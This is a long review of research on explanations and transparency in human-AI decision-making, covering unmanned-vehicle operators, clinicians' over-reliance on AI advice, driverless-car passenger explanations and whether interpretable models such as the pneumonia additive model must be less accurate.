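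In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested three levels of transparency on people acting as operators of several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each level. In three of the eight, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's wishes.

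Performance and trust both increased with transparency. Workload did not rise, by either participants' own ratings or objective measures, and participants took no longer to respond. Mercado and colleagues note that this differs from earlier research, in which better performance came with more work and slower responses.

Later experiments with similar tasks were in some ways more favourable to transparency. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants with more transparent advice were better at telling good advice from bad, reached correct decisions faster and felt less burdened. Telling them how confident the automation was did not improve their accuracy. When planning *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, researchers at the University of Western Australia estimated from their own earlier studies that high transparency had a benefit of 0.43 standard deviations over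 low transparency, a small to medium effect.

The form of the information may explain why workload fell. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also found faster decisions and lower workload, which it attributes to its use of icons and graphics. Other experiments had mostly given the reasons as text, which takes longer to read. An operator can see at a glance that one vehicle's route is longer than another's, but a written explanation gives her one more thing to read.

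In the same experiment, high transparency made people better at accepting correct advice, but they rejected wrong advice no more often than people with medium transparency. An overall accuracy figure can hide this, because if a system is right most of the time, people can improve their score just by agreeing with it more readily, without getting better at catching the dangerous cases where it is wrong.

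*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 controlled experiments relevant to safety-critical work. Transparency generally helped, though results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the information into the main display. The review describes the effects as promising, with no added workload, when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it. It does not extend this conclusion to people who only monitor a system, as drivers of highly automated vehicles may do for long periods.

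Most of this evidence doesn't come from professionals. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, for example, studied 73 undergraduates. But van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes an experiment with 34 ship navigators supervising an automatic collision-avoidance system. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload, much as in the studies of students. So professional expertise can't be the main reason the vehicle experiments had better results than the apartment ones.

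Showing people more of an AI's reasoning sometimes does harm. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) put participants in charge of a convoy, and a software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Four of its six suggestions in each scenario were right, and participants had to reject the other two. They also had to communicate with command and watch for threats. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three levels of access to RoboLeader's reasoning. When they showed more of the reasoning, performance fell and automation bias, the tendency to go along with the machine, rose.

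*The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a later analysis of eye movements and responses, suggests that people can miss errors when they see either too little of an agent's reasoning or too much. Participants who saw no reasoning were probably complacent, while those who saw the most were more likely "overwhelmed by the amount and/or type of information" and had difficulty using it to decide. In both cases the operator accepts a bad route, so a developer who saw only the acceptance rate could easily add more explanation when the operator already had too much.

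In her dissertation, Wright (2016) suggests that giving operators more information about the task environment might reduce some of the harm. This makes more sense if operators struggled because they had too few facts to check the agent's reasons against than if they struggled because they had too much information.

The vehicle experiments have their own weakness, because all the missions were simulated. In the studies by Mercado and Wright, the advice was wrong in about a third of cases, so the operators knew that mistakes would be frequent. But an airline's diversion assistant might be right hundreds of times in a row. A pilot who has never seen it fail has much less reason to read its explanations closely, and none of these experiments shows how she would use them after a year.

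### The theory of autonomy depletion

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026) tries to explain the conflicting results with a single mathematical theory. It argues that an explanation prompts people to question their own judgement, for example by mentioning factors they hadn't considered, and that this uses up working memory. When the load exceeds their capacity, they begin to lose their sense of control over the decision, which the paper calls autonomy, and eventually they stop engaging with the system.

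They represent autonomy as a quantity, A, that drifts up or down over time with random fluctuations, like a share price in some financial models. The direction of the drift depends on the amount of information, I, on a scale from 0 to 5:

drift = 0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

At an information level of 1, the drift is +0.04, so autonomy tends to grow. The drift becomes negative above a level of about 1.53, reaching −0.04 at level 2 and −0.26 at level 4. In the standard version of the model, a person starts with an autonomy of 1 and disengages when it falls to 0.5. Under these assumptions, someone at level 4 disengages after about 2.5 time units on average, or about 25 minutes if one unit is ten minutes, as the researchers assume.

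This derivation shows what would happen if people behaved as the equations describe. Margondai and Mouloua then ran 5,000 simulated histories for each condition and got an average of 2.49 units, close to the theory's prediction. They present this as confirmation, but the simulated people followed the same equations, so the match confirms only that the algebra is right.

The researchers also simulated three policies for giving information. With maximum transparency, 96% of the simulated users disengaged and decision quality averaged 6.4. With no transparency, only 10% disengaged but quality was 4.1. A policy that adjusted the information to the user's current state produced the highest quality, 7.8, although 47% still disengaged. The researchers had already assumed that moderate transparency works best, so these results are not independent support for it. Their formula for decision quality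 rises with information and then falls, and they chose the load parameters to reproduce the same pattern.

Some of the published figures don't follow from the equations either. With no information, the drift is 0.10, so average autonomy should grow to about 2.7 after ten time units, but the results table lists 1.27.

The theory has no human data of its own yet, but Margondai and Mouloua say that a test with human participants is under way. They also make predictions that would count against the theory if they failed. For example, they expect people with a larger working memory to keep going longer under high transparency. Their most useful suggestion, which is plausible and worth testing, is that an explanation a doctor welcomes at the start of a shift might be too much for her six hours later. For now, neither 1.53 nor 25 minutes is a sound design limit for a real display. The theory also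 concerns people who give up on a system, whereas the participants in the apartment experiments kept using the model and missed its mistake.

### Showing the explanation in layers

A designer who worries about overload could show a short explanation first and keep the rest one click away. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest that systems might hide a model's internals until the user asks for them, but they did not test the idea.

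In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) set out design principles that let users control how much they see. They point out that a typical explanation of a recommended drug dose might list age at +0.12 and blood pressure at −0.08, when a practitioner wants to know why the dose makes clinical sense. They propose instead a system that talks the user through the recommendation in terms of her profession and adapts to what she already knows.

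The principles draw on existing theory, on interviews and observation with six nursing staff in German home care, and on interviews with six AI experts. This is a reasonable way to find out what people want from an explanation, but it can't show whether they would catch more errors with it. A language model that can make recommendations sound clinically sensible might also make a wrong one sound sensible. Meske and colleagues recognise that somebody has to ensure such explanations remain faithful.

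Experiments that compare different amounts of explanation give some indirect support for starting with a short one. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes a test of a breast-cancer decision aid under conditions ranging from no explanation to increasingly detailed ones. More explanation generally reduced the mental demand on users, but demand rose in the fourth condition, which added more complex and detailed information. A short explanation can therefore save effort compared with none, presumably because users no longer have to work out the system's reasoning themselves. The researchers add that an explanation's fit with the user's own way of thinking matters as well as its length.

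*Engaging with AI* (2025) compares six kinds of support and scores each for the information load it places on the user. Two clearly improved accuracy: a visual explanation with a moderate score (1.749) and a simple display of the AI's confidence with a low score (0.602). But the six also differed in kind, so load may not explain why some worked better than others. Confidence information helped here but not in the vehicle experiment, which is another reason to doubt that one type of display will work everywhere.

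A more basic problem with explanations on request is that the user has to suspect something before she asks. The participants who overpriced the three-bathroom apartment had all the relevant facts in front of them and didn't notice the odd one. Putting the weights behind a button would have made the screen tidier, but anyone who accepted the price without a second thought would have had no reason to press it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* studies operators who can select their own level of information over 150 simulated missions. For safety, the important measure in such a test is how often people ask for more information on the missions where the advice is wrong.

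The apartment experiments suggest that the first layer should include warnings about unusual cases. The red warning worked because it appeared without anyone asking and described the case, not the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to detect unusual cases and raise such warnings automatically. This would be harder in practice than in the experiment, where the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. If a detector flagged every third patient, people would soon ignore its warnings.

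They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the system's. In the third experiment, seeing the weights did not make people who had done this any worse at spotting errors. A radiologist could read a scan before looking at the AI's result, though this would take longer. A pilot with a failed engine may not have the extra time, but she could still note which airport she would choose before looking at the list.

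### When overload is likely

The apartment and vehicle results may differ because people had to notice the errors in different ways. In Mercado's missions, the agent went wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. An operator who can see what a plan is based on has a good chance of noticing that it conflicts with her orders. In the apartment task, the clue was three bathrooms in a one-bedroom home. The weights didn't help people notice this and gave them something else to think about. An explanation is most likely to hide an error when it describes the model's internal workings and the evidence of the error lies in the case itself. This is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways, but it fits Wright's suggestion that operators need more facts about their surroundings.

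Overload is more likely when people have other tasks to do. Wright's participants had to watch for threats and answer messages while they read RoboLeader's reasons. A display that works well for someone doing one task at a desk may fail when that person is also flying an aircraft. Dense text and long lists of numbers add to the load, while graphics that the reader can compare at a glance seem to reduce it.

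The diversion assistant would therefore serve a crew poorly after an engine failure if it listed the weights given to crosswind, fuel and runway length. A one-line note that the stopping distance does not allow for the failed engine would be more useful. It would alert the pilots to a specific gap that they know how to deal with, and it would answer a question that pilots in Zhang's study asked. The developer and the certifier still need the weights.

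Asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out if it overloads them. In the first apartment experiment, the people who saw the two weights expressed slightly more confidence in the model and also stayed closest to its worst prediction. A better test is to plant known errors in the system's advice, have people use it during their normal duties, and count how many errors they reject with each version of the explanation.

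## Do explanations help experts and ordinary users rely on AI correctly?

Over-reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A good explanation helps users tell right advice from wrong. An explanation that only makes them more willing to accept any advice reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

As in the vehicle experiments, a single accuracy figure can hide whether people rely on the AI correctly. Suppose an AI system reads 100 scans and gets 90 right. A doctor who accepts every reading also gets 90 right, which may be better than she would do alone, but she catches none of the ten errors. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues measure over-reliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong predictions that people accept, which is 100% for this doctor (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*,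 2022).

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two measures that require each person to answer once before seeing the AI's advice. The first is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's is right. The second is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's is wrong. Both figures should be close to 100%.

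### Trust is a different thing

Many studies measure how much people say they trust a system or how satisfied they are with its explanations. A 2024 review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found that explanations were associated with higher reported trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Higher trust is an improvement only if the systems deserved it, and trust ratings don't measure that.

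Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to whether the advice is right. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that clinicians trusted an AI diagnosis slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own. The correlation was 0.087 and was measured only on images where the clinician and the AI agreed. Their reasons would also overlap if both made the same mistake for the same reason. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

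*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) concludes that physicians are unlikely to adopt a language model's conclusions in high-risk situations without transparent justification. Developers also need to know whether such justification would persuade physicians even when the model is wrong.

Even studies that measure accuracy can miss over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so a participant who accepted all of it would have appeared to rely on it correctly.

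### Clinicians and image explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how wrong AI advice affects clinicians' diagnoses. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

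Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose about half the clinicians to see heat maps of the X-rays as well.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. Clinicians using the biased model were right 2.3 points more often (after rounding) with heat maps than without, but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with an effect between a loss of 2.7 points and a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped a little. Even a gain of 7.2 points would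 not have offset the 11.3-point drop.

These heat maps plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To use that clue, a clinician would have to notice the highlighted bone, work out that the model was probably using it to estimate the patient's age, and conclude that the pneumonia score was worthless. As Sarah Jabbour described the problem, the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

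Another experiment from 2022 compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. Of the 220 US physicians in the study, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays with advice from a supposed AI tool, which was right about six and wrong about two. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the areas that supported the proposed diagnosis. Others saw the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of that diagnosis. Radiologists on the research team prepared all the explanations, so even the wrong diagnoses came with professional-looking support.

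When the advice was right, physicians with boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those with example images. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. For one patient with a dislocated joint at the collarbone, all 75 physicians who got correct advice with boxes made the diagnosis, but only 3 of the 23 who got wrong advice with boxes did.

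Across all cases, physicians were right 75.7% of the time with boxes and 70.7% with example images. These totals favor boxes, but physicians with boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that they were checking it less. Their ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so ratings alone would not have revealed this effect. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind is better than none.

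Most later studies also found that heat maps add little. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

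Explanations did improve radiologists' performance in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. The radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those with an explainable system reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on diseased and on healthy images) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those with an unexplained one. Both groups detected 90.4% of disease, so the explanations did not help radiologists find more lesions. The gain must have come from healthy images, where the explanations apparently helped them avoid false alarms, which lead to unnecessary tests.

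Whether an explanation helps also depends on the kind of error. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of cancer staging, observed radiologists using three types of explanation. One type exposed local errors by letting them verify individual lesions, but it did not let them evaluate how the system had reached the overall stage. Another, which followed clinical reasoning most closely, produced the strongest trust but also increased cognitive load.

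### Advice from language models

A language model can give a clinician a fluent argument with references, which looks much easier to evaluate than a coloured patch. Chanda and colleagues tested this with CORA, a system that answers medical questions by searching guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and links to its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They first answered each question on their own, then read CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

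Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. Overall, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Some of the gain may have come from taking a second look at the questions, which the study can't rule out because it had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA.

The average again concealed a problem. When a physician was wrong and CORA right, she switched 64.3% of the time. When she was right and CORA wrong, she kept her answer 64.6% of the time. Both figures depended heavily on what she thought of the sources:

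| Physician's judgement of the sources | Switched to CORA's answer when she was wrong and it was right | Kept her own answer when she was right and CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians reasonably paid attention to the sources. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority saw at least one supporting source and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But in the minority of cases where a wrong answer seemed well supported, physicians gave up a correct answer about two times in three.

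These figures are less reliable than those from Jabbour's trial because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad sources. Physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously, although they were instructed to judge the two separately. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only 48 decisions. Still, the pattern matches the chest X-ray experiment: the kind of support that makes people accept good advice also makes them accept bad advice.

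CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that many newer ones outperform. A stronger model would give wrong advice less often, but users wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of its errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

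*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several other trials that tested whether access to a language model helps at all, which is a broader question than whether its explanations help. In one randomised trial, giving physicians GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians using AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

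### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

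Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might put less effort into both, but that advice may go too far. The analysis combines very different tasks and kinds of explanation, so poor designs could mask the effect of a good one. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect interactions between such factors. The analysis also looks at overall performance, which can hide over-reliance.

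Performance did depend on whether the people were better at the task than the AI. When they were, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task probably also have a better sense of when to trust themselves.

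*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that these experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly involve systems that sort cases into categories. A later synthesis by Wang and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, found that clinicians with language models do better on average than those without them on several diagnostic measures, though the size of the benefit varied and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias. The result fits the older finding that AI helps people improve on their own performance, but the synthesis doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

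### Does expertise protect people?

The apartment experiments did not settle whether professionals are better than the public at catching a model's mistakes. If the bird example is typical, they should be, at least where they know more than the AI, but the medical evidence is less reassuring.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Their accuracy was about 80%, but it fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Accuracy fell less among more experienced radiologists, but the drop was still large. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, found that qualified radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study grouped newly qualified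 radiographers with veterans, which may have hidden some of the benefit of experience. Participants also viewed the images on their own devices instead of clinical screens.

Experts and novices also respond differently to explanations. In the chest X-ray experiment, when the AI's advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists more than example images did only when the AI's stated confidence was high. Boxes helped radiologists more only when it was low. The researchers suggest that confident advice with a clear box easily sways non-specialists, while specialists distrust low-confidence advice supported only by a vague comparison. Radiologists also rated correct and incorrect advice more differently in usefulness than non-radiologists did, so they seem to have had some sense of which advice was correct.

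Novices therefore stand to gain more from good advice, while experts are somewhat better at resisting bad advice. In Vaccaro's meta-analysis, however, the type of participant made no significant difference. None of these results supports a safety plan that relies on a specialist to notice that a system is wrong when its explanation sounds plausible.

Experts can also rely on AI too little. CORA's physicians, most of them fully qualified, rejected correct advice in more than a third of the cases where they needed it. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that physicians and patients tend to tolerate errors from AI less than errors from human doctors, and that trust is hard to restore after a system makes a mistake. If a hospital responds to over-reliance on an AI system by telling staff to be suspicious of all its advice, it may lose much of the system's benefit.

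### Passengers and driverless cars

Ordinary users often get no advice from the AI to accept or reject. A passenger in a driverless car, for example, may only want to know what the car is doing and whether to worry. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, tested which explanations best help such passengers understand the car's behaviour.

He recruited 101 people in the United Kingdom and randomly divided them into four groups. Each person looked at 24 driving scenes, shown as sequences of still pictures, and imagined riding in the blue car. Everyone saw the same scenes, but the captions differed. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, a guide published by the University of York, describe the four types:

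- A "why" explanation gives the reason for an action, for example that the car stopped because another vehicle pulled out.
- A "why not" explanation gives the reason the car did not do something else, such as continue along the road.
- A "what if" explanation gives the outcome that would follow from a particular action.
- A "what" explanation describes the action and gives no reason.

The scenes covered normal driving, near misses, collisions and encounters with emergency vehicles. Omeiza made the cars drive on the right and invented new road signs to reduce the advantage of experienced drivers. Participants then took a 30-question quiz without captions. They had to identify who had broken a rule, predict what the car would do next, and choose the statement that best fitted a scene.

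The "why not" group averaged 20.2 correct answers, the "why" group 17.8, the "what" group 16.1 and the "what if" group 15.5. The type of explanation mattered most in scenes with emergency vehicles, followed by collisions, and made no significant difference in normal driving or near misses. People can follow an ordinary left turn without much help, but a car that stops despite having the right of way is harder to understand.

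The advantage of "why not" may come partly from its captions containing more information than the "why" captions in near misses and collisions. In both, Omeiza's template for "why not" included an emphatic statement of the road rule, and for collisions it also explained why the car had not reacted in time. But in the emergency scenes, the two templates called for nearly the same information, and the "why not" group still did significantly better. *Why Not Explain?*, the published version of the study, concludes that causal explanations improve understanding. That holds for "why" and "why not", but the "what if" group, whose captions also counted as causal, scored no better than the group given no reasons.

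The explanations people rated highest were not the ones that taught them the most. On a five-point scale, the "why" group rated its captions 3.83 and the "why not" group rated its captions 3.34. Across all participants, these ratings did not correlate significantly with quiz scores, and changes in trust were almost unrelated to quiz scores.

Most measures of trust in driverless cars fell during the study, although Omeiza had expected trust to rise with understanding. Participants had just watched the car fail to avoid several collisions, and one commented that they would expect it to avoid them more often. Someone who understands a car's limits better may be right to trust it less. The study can't show whether passengers would intervene at the right moment, because they had no controls and the captions were always accurate.

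### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They therefore dispute the idea that people over-rely on AI whatever it shows them. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task from scratch, so participants had little reason to check. If an explanation makes checking much easier, over-reliance should fall.

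They tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Solving a maze that size is slow, but checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker. When the same path appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to fifty also reduced over-reliance.

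In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that people don't follow advice they know is wrong.

This theory explains part of the clinical evidence. Physicians who thought that none of CORA's sources supported its answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. The apparent lack of support was a sign that CORA's answer might be wrong. In the cancer-staging study, the explanation that let radiologists check individual lesions also helped them find local errors.

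Ease of checking doesn't explain the other results as well. A box on an X-ray takes only a moment to look at, yet physicians who saw boxes still misdiagnosed most of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. In the maze, a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct, but a box around a real shadow on a lung doesn't prove the diagnosis, because several diseases can cause the same shadow. Similarly, a real medical source can support the wrong answer for a particular patient. A wrong diagnosis can therefore have a persuasive argument behind it, even when the explanation is faithful to the model.

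Another limitation of the blue path is that a program could draw it only because it could detect walls. A medical system that could detect its own errors as reliably would hardly need a doctor to check for them.

Designers can sometimes force people to check the AI's advice, for example by making them wait before they see its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment, such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct advice.

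Making explanations easy to check is likely to work best for claims with a definite test. If the diversion assistant says that Geneva is unsuitable because the crosswind exceeds the aircraft's limit, the crew can compare the two numbers and reject the advice if the assistant has used an old wind report. This is also a "why not" explanation, the type that helped Omeiza's participants most. If the assistant says that Paris offers the best balance of safety and convenience, the crew can read the explanation just as quickly but has no comparable way to check it.

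## Does an explainable model have to perform worse?

People can check an interpretable model's advice, but many engineers believe that such models are less accurate. If they are right, a hospital that insists on an interpretable model accepts some extra wrong diagnoses in return for a better chance of catching others.

### Where the claim comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic statement of the claim that interpretable models predict less accurately in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. Random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. His error rates supported the grades, but they compared single trees with forests, so they could not show that every kind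 of interpretable model would predict less accurately.

The best-known chart of the trade-off is based on much less evidence. It appeared in 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI, and it showed accuracy falling smoothly as models became easier to explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that the chart was "not generated by any data" and had no units on its axes (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018). She also doubts that a fair experiment would produce such a curve. A fair experiment would use up-to-date methods for both explainable and unexplainable models, whereas people often compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a modern neural network.

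The idea still appears in practical advice. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* warns governments that neural networks often involve a trade-off between performance and explainability. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation*, a companion to his York guide on requirements, lists accuracy among the things developers must weigh against interpretability, though it notes Rudin's objection. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Brookings says only that there is often a trade-off and Rudin denies that there is *necessarily* one.

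### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

Another program in the project learned simple rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the rule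 to send such patients home, it would have withheld the care that was keeping them alive.

The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and the networks may have rated them as low-risk too. The researchers decided the networks were too dangerous to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

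Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the datasets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. They used a generalised additive model, which has a separate curve for each input. Each curve converts its input's value into risk points, and the model adds up the points. Unlike the straight lines in a linear regression, these curves can bend. In the pneumonia model, risk stays flat until age 50, rises slowly until 66 and then climbs steeply until 90. A second version also adds points for some pairs of inputs, such as age combined with cancer.

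They tested the same methods on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUROC figures were:

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

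The additive models matched or beat the opaque ones. The table leaves out the 1990s neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say it beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put it roughly level with the best additive model.

The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. An expert can delete any of these terms or redraw its curve without retraining the rest of the model.

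Accuracy tests would not have revealed the danger, because the patients in the test set had received the same kind of care as those in the training set. The asthma pattern therefore improved predictions for both. Deleting the pattern would probably lower the model's score while making it safer for decisions about admission. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that the uncorrected model works well for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

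Doctors could spot the asthma problem because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Other patterns were harder to judge, such as a sudden rise in risk at about age 86 in the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the rise may be an artefact of the model. A model's size can also make it hard to judge. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers examined only the six most important ones for each of three patients.

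### Why a simple model can be as accurate

Breiman's paper also contains the idea behind the main theoretical argument against the trade-off. He noticed that a dataset often supports many different models of about equal accuracy. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of near-equal models formally. With ε for the tolerance, a model f belongs to the set if

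L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

L(f) is the model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are on average. L(best) is the lowest loss among the candidate models. The developer chooses ε, the extra loss that still counts as "nearly as good". For example, if loss is the percentage of wrong predictions, the best model gets 8% wrong, and ε is one percentage point, then the set contains every model that gets at most 9% wrong.

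Rudin argues that this set is often large, and that a large set probably contains at least one model that a person can follow. Size alone doesn't guarantee this, because all the models in the set could be complicated. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) therefore adds the assumption that every complex model has a simpler one that behaves almost identically. Models can be pictured as points in space, with similar models close together. If the set of good models is wide enough to contain a ball around some complex model, it also contains the simpler model near the centre of that ball. A larger set has room for more such balls and so contains more simple models.

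The set tends to be large when the data are noisy, meaning that the outcome depends partly on chance or unrecorded facts. Two pneumonia patients with identical records may have different outcomes, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and a simpler one can easily do almost as well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) says the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise. Whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, for example, rarely depends on chance.

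Semenova and colleagues suggest that developers try several very different standard methods on a dataset. If the methods perform about equally well, the set of good models is probably large, and an interpretable one is worth looking for. The pneumonia data pass this check, since all five methods in the table came within 0.015 of one another. The check should use data the models haven't seen, because a complicated model can do well on its training data by memorising them. Semenova and colleagues define the set of good models by performance on the training data, but *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which applies the idea to driving scenes, also gives a definition based on separate validation data.

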